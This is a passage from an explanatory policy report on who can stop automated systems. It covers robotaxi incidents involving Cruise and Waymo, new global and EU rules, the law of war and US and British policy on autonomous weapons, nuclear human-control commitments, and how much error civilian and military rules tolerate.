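Companies also employ people who help their cars from a distance. In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the software keeps steering and braking while a worker at a control centre might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. According to the French transport directorate DGITM (2024), French law distinguishes operators, who carry out remote interventions, from supervisors, who are responsible for checking that operators follow the procedures. A remote assistant's power over the car depends on a working network connection and on how many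 other cars need help at the same time.

In June 2026 governments adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two identical sets of rules, one of which is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle standards. Manufacturers will have to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to safety audits and monitor their vehicles continuously. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. Countries can still opt out under the procedure quoted in a July notice from the United Nations (2026).

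The new rules specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it could be on the hard shoulder, in a parking space or still in its lane.

SAE's *ADS* (2026), a note on the draft from April, observed that manufacturers would have to report a car's failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe location, which the draft didn't define. If that remains the practice, official figures will count a car that stops across a tram line as a success.

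### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report filed the following month with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was supposed to move the car out of traffic after some kinds of collision. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. In this case, the attempt to pull over caused the harm, and the car should have stayed where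 it was.

The stop depended on a diagnosis, as it had at Knight, but here the software made the diagnosis within moments, and a remote assistant had no realistic chance to prevent the car from moving. The dragging would have been prevented by a cruder rule that a car must not move after any possible contact with a person until somebody has checked. Under that rule, a car that hit a plastic bag or a traffic cone might block a lane for several minutes. That seems acceptable on a city street but might not be on a motorway.

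California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for the public on the roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended with the initial stop. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that a poor internet connection had interfered with some showings to regulators, and that staff had not mentioned the dragging to them.

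Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension, and recalled 950 of them in November to change the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA 1.5 million dollars over its incomplete crash reports. The suspension took the whole fleet out of use, which no passenger or remote assistant could have done. But it came three weeks after the crash, partly because the regulator depended on the company for information, and similar crashes could have happened in that time.

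### The Waymo cars that stood still

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city, some with their hazard lights on and traffic building up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo published its own explanation a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that workers fell behind and some cars waited too long for an answer.

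If ten workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can handle 20 a minute. When 40 cars a minute ask for help, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 15 minutes. Ten workers may be enough on a normal day, when cars need help at different times, but they are far too few when one fault affects every car.

Each waiting car was probably in little danger. The harm came from how many cars there were and where they waited, since a blocked junction delays everybody, including fire engines. A safe state for one car may therefore be unsafe for a fleet, and a manufacturer that tests its cars one at a time won't discover this.

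Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively, and so rely less on human confirmation. This is reasonable if the cars handle such junctions well, but Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many needed help or went badly.

### Designing the stop in advance

The city from the previous section could borrow several of these arrangements. Before its AI agent for emergency food grants starts work, the city could set a limit on refusals. For example, the agent could pause if it refuses more than twice the usual share of applicants from one district. A faulty storm feed would probably trip that limit within an hour, even if nobody understood the cause. The payment and letter systems would also need to enforce the limit, because Knight's experience suggests that a figure on a monitoring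 screen is not enough.

The supervisor would also need permission to stop the system first and investigate later. Knight's technicians might have disconnected the router within minutes if a written rule had required it whenever an account exceeded its limit. A false alarm would have delayed some customers' trades, a small loss compared with 10 million dollars a minute. In the city's case, a false alarm would delay food grants, so the city could pair the rule with a short deadline for staff to take over the queue. If the limit had been exceeded, the supervisor should not have to prove afterwards that she was right to stop the system.

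Testing the halt is harder, because the test has to include the conditions in which people will need it. The EU requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to test their arrangements every year. Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A similar test for Waymo's remote workers, based on an ordinary six months, might still have fallen well short of the demand during a power cut across a large part of the city. The city's test should therefore include a day when the feed fails during a flood, with the staff who would actually be on duty taking over.

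Finally, someone must have authority over the whole chain, including the decision to restart it. The EU trading rules are more specific about this than the AI Act. Under them, one decision must be enough to withdraw every order, and only a designated employee may turn a throttled system back on. In the city, where three departments each control part of the agent, a named duty officer could have the power to stop all of it at once. Restarting could require a second person, because the pressure to resume will be strongest while hundreds of applicants are waiting.

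The two driving cases show why these arrangements can't rely on a single command. "Stay where you are" would have protected the woman under the Cruise car, but Waymo's cars blocked the junctions by doing just that. A better default would depend on a fact the car can sense reliably. For example, the car might stay put after contact with anything that could be a person, and otherwise clear the junction before waiting for help.

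## Who may stop a military system under national rules and the law of war?

EU trading rules specify who can withdraw a faulty algorithm's orders and how fast an alert must reach staff. No comparable rules exist for weapons, and the EU's AI Act excludes them. The law of war obliges people to call off certain attacks, but national policies, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, mostly determine whether a weapon's makers give anyone the means to do so.

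### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, regulates how people fight, regardless of who started the war. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that more than 170 states have joined.

The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce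 civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit.

Suppose an operator wants to send a Harop after a radar truck parked beside a market. The truck is a military objective, so the rule of distinction allows the attack. Proportionality depends on how valuable the radar is and how many shoppers the blast would probably kill. If the market closes at six and the truck will still be there at seven, the duty to take precautions may require the operator to wait, so whether the strike is lawful could depend on its timing.

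The Harop can't make this assessment in any legal sense. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. The people who plan, order and carry out an attack must therefore make these judgements themselves, even if the weapon will choose the exact target hours later.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A soldier who can stop an unlawful strike must do so, whereas the AI Act requires a city to give someone the authority to stop a high-risk system but doesn't oblige that person to use it.

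The article doesn't specify whom it binds, whereas the preceding paragraph is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the article above all to those who carry out the attack. When Britain joined the treaty in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". These conditions are close to the three parts of a halt right, since "practical possibility" covers both means and opportunity.

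On the British reading, the duty to cancel an attack could bind a pilot, a drone operator or a commander watching a live feed. It wouldn't bind an engineer at the manufacturer who spots a software fault but has no say over the attack. If an operator's orders reserve the abort command for a superior, the duty falls on the superior, although the operator would presumably have to report what she has seen.

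The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Its version of the duty is in the *Law of War Manual*, which requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks, including calling off an attack because of new information about civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the American wording is looser than the treaty's unqualified requirement. The difference matters less when an attack is clearly illegal, because distinction and proportionality bind American forces too. A commander who learns that the target is a school can't use the inconvenience of stopping as a reason to continue.

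The word "apparent" is harder to apply to an AI decision chain. Suppose the data fusion agent that counted one truck twice also receives an image showing that the truck is an ambulance, but gives it little weight and shows it to nobody. It is hard to argue that this fact has become apparent to a person, so a narrow reading of the article would require less of an army whose people see less of the information its systems hold. But a commander who arranged for nobody to receive such warnings would still have trouble pleading ignorance, because the treaty also requires constant care and feasible efforts to verify the target.

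### When nobody can recall the weapon

On 12 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with a bomb that its crew steered by video from miles away. According to NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, a passenger train appeared on the screen less than a second before impact. The crew couldn't divert the bomb, and it hit the train. They then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. The strikes killed at least ten civilians.

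A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal found no basis for investigating the first strike. Its members disagreed about whether the second involved an element of recklessness, but recommended against investigating that one too. The case shows that the duty to suspend an attack can continue after one weapon can no longer be stopped. Nobody could have done anything about the first bomb by the time the train appeared, but the crew still had a choice about the second. Similarly, if an operator learns that one of six munitions has hit a bus, she may have to recall the other five.

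State practice suggests that Article 57(2)(b) does not require states to build weapons that somebody can recall, although it could be read that way. Armies have always fired artillery shells that nobody can call back, and few lawyers consider shells unlawful for that reason. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, when what the gunners knew on firing is probably still true. That information is more likely to be out of date when a munition can search for nine hours before it strikes.

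Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 2 per cent chance that civilians arrive near the radar truck and stay there, making the attack unlawful. The chance that this has happened is about 0.2 per cent after one minute, 11 per cent after an hour and 66 per cent after nine hours. A commander who can't abort the attack when civilians arrive has to allow for that risk before launch, by choosing a shorter flight, a smaller area, an emptier place or a narrower type of target. These precautions have to provide the protection that the duty to suspend the attack would provide if there were a recall command.

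### Human judgement without approval of each attack

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires people to follow the law of war when they use these weapons but does not explain that law, which other documents cover. Its central rule is that the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

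In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level of judgment may vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within one weapon. "Judgment" is also broader than control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. The commander who activated a weapon for one hour over one stretch of sea exercised judgment when she set those limits.

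The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement, but one judgement can cover many strikes, so it doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. A ban on autonomous attacks would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention. When the Pentagon released the current version, its policy official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

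Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, described a similar view of human judgement in 2026. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. In his version, people exercise most of their judgement before the attack, when somebody decides whether to trust the system.

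Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons. A flexible standard is easier to defend than this criticism suggests, since no single rule would suit both a Patriot battery and a drone hunting trucks near a town. But the standard is hard to enforce because the directive gives no example of a level of judgement that would be too low. An officer who thinks a particular use goes too far has little in the text to cite.

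### Time limits, area limits and the off switch

The directive requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to hunt radar trucks along ten kilometres of coast for one hour. After 58 minutes it starts following a truck, which turns inland and leaves the area. The munition has to break off or ask the operator, and without a link to her it can only break off. This resembles Oktenli's rule that a system should abort when authorisation doesn't arrive, and it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a fault.

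However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could intend a nine-hour search over a whole province. Time and area limits also would not help detect a mistake inside the approved area, such as the munition mistaking an ambulance for a radar truck after 20 minutes.

Other provisions of the directive cover switching a weapon off. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The controls must show the weapon's status and distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

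This is the closest the directive comes to a general right to halt, but it doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the system, how quickly, or whether deactivation must come before the harm. An automatic cut-off might satisfy it. Only the definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets anything like a deadline. The directive refers throughout to "commanders and operators" without dividing the power to abort between them. Unit orders and rules of engagement must do that, and armed forces rarely publish them.

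People can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways only if someone notices the behaviour. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

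Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at such an early stage that their teams may not have planned the monitoring yet. Alissa Czyz, the GAO's director for the review, also pointed out that the guidelines are a memo, not a binding instruction. But if a project is a weapon system under Directive 3000.09, the directive requires monitoring for changes that call for new tests.

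### The senior review and its exemptions

Senior U.S. defense officials can stop an autonomous weapon by refusing to approve its development or fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it.

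Before development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement, includes the limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check the results of realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to deceive the weapon. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and lawyers must have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

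The review gives officials strong power, but they use it months or years before an attack. Even if they approve a working abort command, they can't ensure that the operator will have time to use it during a particular attack.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Since the defence authorisation act for 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver. Outsiders can see little of the process. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review under the original 2012 directive. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or perhaps the Pentagon kept the reviews secret. Congress has since ordered yearly reports on approvals and deployments, but these go to its own committees.

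The main exemption is for supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave little time to respond or involve many weapons at once. Suppose 20 attack drones reach a base within a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. She can approve only six, so the other 14 get through. If the defences fire on their own while she watches, they may stop all 20, and she can still order a ceasefire if a friendly aircraft appears.

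These defences are exempt only from the extra senior approval. The military still has to test them, have lawyers review them, train the operators and provide a way to switch the weapons off. The exemption relies on supervision in situations where the supervisor has the least time to intervene. Its other conditions, that the weapon defends something specific and targets only equipment, probably limit harm more reliably. Commanders can't move a weapon out of the exempt category on their own authority.

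### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces choose what to attack, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg News revealed its contents in June. A new chapter on the future contains the passage mentioned earlier about AI that initiates actions while people monitor.

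If weapons came to work that way, a supervisor's delay would allow a strike instead of holding it up. The doctrine doesn't authorise any such weapon, and the directive's review would still apply. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. According to Bloomberg, it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

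On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Corrective action would include aborting a strike, but it might also include fixing the software the following week.

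(The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.)

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December 2026 no updated directive had appeared in public, so the 2023 version remains the latest one available. The Pentagon could have replaced it without the change becoming public, since the April doctrine went unreported for about two months.

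| Document or plan | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on stopping a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest published policy | Requires a way to deactivate weapons, plus senior review of some |
| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Adopted but not public | Anticipates AI that acts while people monitor |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | In force | Orders a new directive but doesn't rewrite the weapon rules itself |
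| Updated directive | Overdue, none published | Unknown |
| Senate defence bill | Proposal | Would make supervision and a means of intervention legal requirements |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for October 2027 | No new power to halt weapons announced |

### The Senate's proposed rules

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, although it must notify Congress of changes within 30 days. A statute would be harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add detail.

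The bill would require systems to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them. Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would write the Pentagon's senior review into law and create a register of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

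The Senate text goes further than the directive in one respect, because the directive defines a class of autonomous weapons that operators needn't be able to override. How much further depends on what "allow for supervision" means. If someone must be able to intervene during every attack, American forces could not legally use a Harop to hunt for targets without a link. If designers need only provide an abort command for use when a link exists, very little would change. In either case, the records would help investigators establish what the weapon had detected and when a person could have known.

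None of this is law yet. The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate voted on 14 July against taking up its committee's bill and had not returned to it by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were then negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will have to start over. The rules could well return, because Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, co-sponsored the bill on which much of the Senate text is based.

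### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command dedicated to building and providing autonomous systems for all the US armed forces. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reported that a four-star officer would lead it. The announcement set up a project team to plan the command, which doesn't exist yet.

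Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders, in an internal memo of 30 November, aimed to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027 and a nominee to lead it by 7 January. Accounts differ on how much of this requires Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised in law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing powers if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget powers Hegseth wants might need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support for the command in the defence bill was weak by early December.

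The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Nothing published so far gives it authority over when troops must abort an attack. It could still affect their ability to abort, because whoever buys and tests a drone influences how well its abort function works when the communications link is poor.

The Senate's version of the command would have operational test authority, so an organisation meant to field drones quickly would help judge whether they are ready. EU trading rules avoid a similar conflict by requiring someone who doesn't report to the trader to also monitor the algorithm. The Senate bill also gives a role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

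### Britain's policy

Britain, unlike the United States, is bound by Article 57(2)(b), subject to its declaration about authority and practical possibility. The Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance.

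British policy therefore doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack either. If a British commander restricted a munition to one hour over empty sea, she could argue that setting those limits counted as human involvement. The argument would be much weaker for nine hours over a town, because she would know too little about who might be there by the end of that period.

The clearest difference is that Britain declares some weapons unacceptable, while the Pentagon's directive sets conditions for approval and prohibits no particular weapon. But the Pentagon publishes definitions, a flow chart and the titles of the officials who must approve a weapon, so outsiders can tell which procedure should apply. Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee asked for one in 2023, and the government declined. In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry added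 a more detailed internal rulebook, JSP 936, which makes named senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI in their part of the organisation. The rulebook clarifies whom to hold responsible, but not who can abort a particular attack.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year, and Britain has separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no similar public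 commitment by then.

These are political commitments that no treaty enforces. The American commitments have partly changed since. Guidance issued with a 2024 memorandum on AI, National Security Memorandum-25, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its guidance without repeating the prohibition in its public text, though the government may have kept the prohibition in a classified annex. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

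The stricter rule makes sense because nobody can recall a nuclear ballistic missile once it has launched, so a human on the loop who watches it leave is no safeguard. An operator may still be able to abort an attack by a conventional munition while it is still searching for a target.

The Senate committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. The 2022 commitment is broader because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out. If an early-warning system reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the committee's bill would allow AI to produce that report on its own as long as a person gave the launch order. The 2022 wording would also require a human in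 the loop for the warning, because a president in full control of the launch could still be acting on a false alarm.

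## How much error do civilian and military rules tolerate?

None of these military rules, from the duty to cancel an attack to the promises about nuclear weapons, specifies how often a system may be wrong. Some civilian rules do, but comparing the two sets of rules requires separating how often a system errs, how much harm an error does, and whether the law excuses it.

Suppose a claims agent wrongly refuses one claim in 200, and a munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 flights. The agent errs more often, but the munition's errors are far more severe. Neither error rate establishes whether anyone broke the law. The insurer owes the customer her money even if nobody was at fault, whereas a commander who attacks a bus after an honest and reasonable mistake may not have violated the law of war.

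### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. European and American rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

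Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, because small risks add up across an aircraft's systems much as they do across the steps of a decision chain.

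The limit also depends on severity. The rules allow about one failure in ten million hours if it might kill a few people, and about one in 100,000 hours if it mainly gives the crew much more work.

Test flights can't confirm the strictest figure, since one aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts and the way backups combine. This doesn't work for software, because bugs don't come from wear. The guidance therefore sets no failure probability for software errors and instead requires stricter development and checking when the consequences would be worse. If a regulator applied the one-in-a-billion limit to a neural network that recognises pedestrians, the manufacturer would have no accepted way to prove the network met it.

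### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. An average driver would be a lower standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages.

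Some of the best evidence on how driverless cars compare with people comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of all drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
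| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies only about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 under the benchmark, so the exact percentage could easily change. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. People don't report every crash to the police, so the company adjusts the human injury figure upwards using an estimate based on national data. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

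IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute that American insurers fund, found a similar pattern over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

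Neither comparison uses Britain's benchmark. Waymo has modelled an attentive, unimpaired driver for other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

If impaired and distracted people drove 10 per cent of the miles and had 60 per cent of the injury crashes, the remaining drivers would have about 1.7 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 60 per cent lower. For the careful drivers to match Waymo, impaired and distracted drivers would have to account for about 84 per cent of the crashes. The 10 and 60 per cent shares are invented, but the calculation suggests that Waymo's cars probably meet the British standard on city streets, at least on average.

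An average can hide a situation that the cars handle badly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of its robotaxis entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the incidents in closed freeway lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. The same month, the regulator NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may pass school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. In Austin, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said its cars had improved and had received no citations since March.

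A careful and competent driver doesn't pass a school bus while a child is crossing. British courts judge careless driving by how someone drove on a particular occasion, so thousands of miles without a crash wouldn't be a defence for passing the bus. A regulator could reasonably require self-driving cars to have a low crash rate and also to behave correctly in a list of dangerous situations, since a software fault may affect every car in the fleet.

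### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act does not set a numerical error limit for high-risk systems or require them to match human performance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. Under Article 9, the provider must define measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The Act contains no benchmarks, but it requires the European Commission to encourage work on them.

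The provider therefore chooses the figure, and a regulator can later object that it wasn't appropriate. This gives companies a good deal of freedom, but a single figure for all high-risk systems would make little sense because the Act covers both software that ranks job applicants and software that controls parts of the electricity supply.

A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a system makes. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a city for emergency food grants, and 900 qualify. One agent's only mistakes are refusing 40 qualified applicants. Another's only mistakes are paying 40 unqualified applicants. Both are 96 per cent accurate, but the first leaves 40 households without food money, while the second costs the city 40 grants. The city should ask for both error rates and compare them with those of its own caseworkers, who also wrongly refuse people.

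Article 15 also requires designers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. This would apply to a grant agent that learned from its own past refusals, but not to the military data fusion agent that counted one truck twice.

### Why no rule permits a share of mistaken attacks

No public rule sets a general percentage of attacks that may hit the wrong target, but military law does limit how often some weapons may fail to stop themselves. A 1996 protocol to the UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

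Engineers can test such a mechanism in an empty field. The share of mistaken attacks is harder to regulate because it depends heavily on where troops use the weapon. Suppose a munition recognises 99 per cent of radar trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary lorries for them. On a coastal road with ten radar trucks and 100 lorries, it picks about ten real targets and one wrong one, so about 9 per cent of its targets are mistakes. Near a town with ten radar trucks and 2,000 lorries, the same munition picks about ten real targets and 20 wrong ones, so about 67 per cent are mistakes. Its certificate therefore couldn't give a single figure for the share of mistaken attacks that would hold in both places.

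A permitted error rate would also conflict with the principle of distinction, under which attackers may never aim at civilians. A commander could read a 5 per cent limit as permission for five wrong targets in every hundred. Armies might still accept an error rate internally. Israeli officers, for example, reportedly accepted a rate of about 10 per cent from Lavender, a program that recommended people as targets.

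The expected number of civilian deaths in an attack differs from an error rate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officers needed the defense secretary's approval for air strikes they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. This threshold determined who had to approve a strike. It applied to deaths that planners expected from hitting the right target, so it did not set an acceptable level of error.

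Three outcomes of a strike on the radar truck beside the market show the difference:

| Outcome | Mistake | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| The munition hits the truck and kills two shoppers, as the commander expected | None | Were two expected deaths excessive for the advantage of destroying the radar? |
| It hits the truck and kills twelve people, because a bus has just arrived | The estimate of civilian harm | Could she have foreseen the bus, or called off the attack in time? |
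| It hits an ambulance that it has identified as the truck | The target | Was it reasonable to rely on the identification, and had people done what was feasible to verify it? |

Proportionality can make a strike on a radar lawful even though civilians die, but it can't justify choosing an ambulance as the target, however important the radar is.

### What a reasonable commander could know

Courts judge an attack by the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating northern Norway during his army's retreat. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because, as the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

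Later case law requires more than honesty from a commander. In its 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected when making reasonable use of the available information. Under this test, a commander who ignores drone images available to her can't defend herself by saying her mistake was honest.

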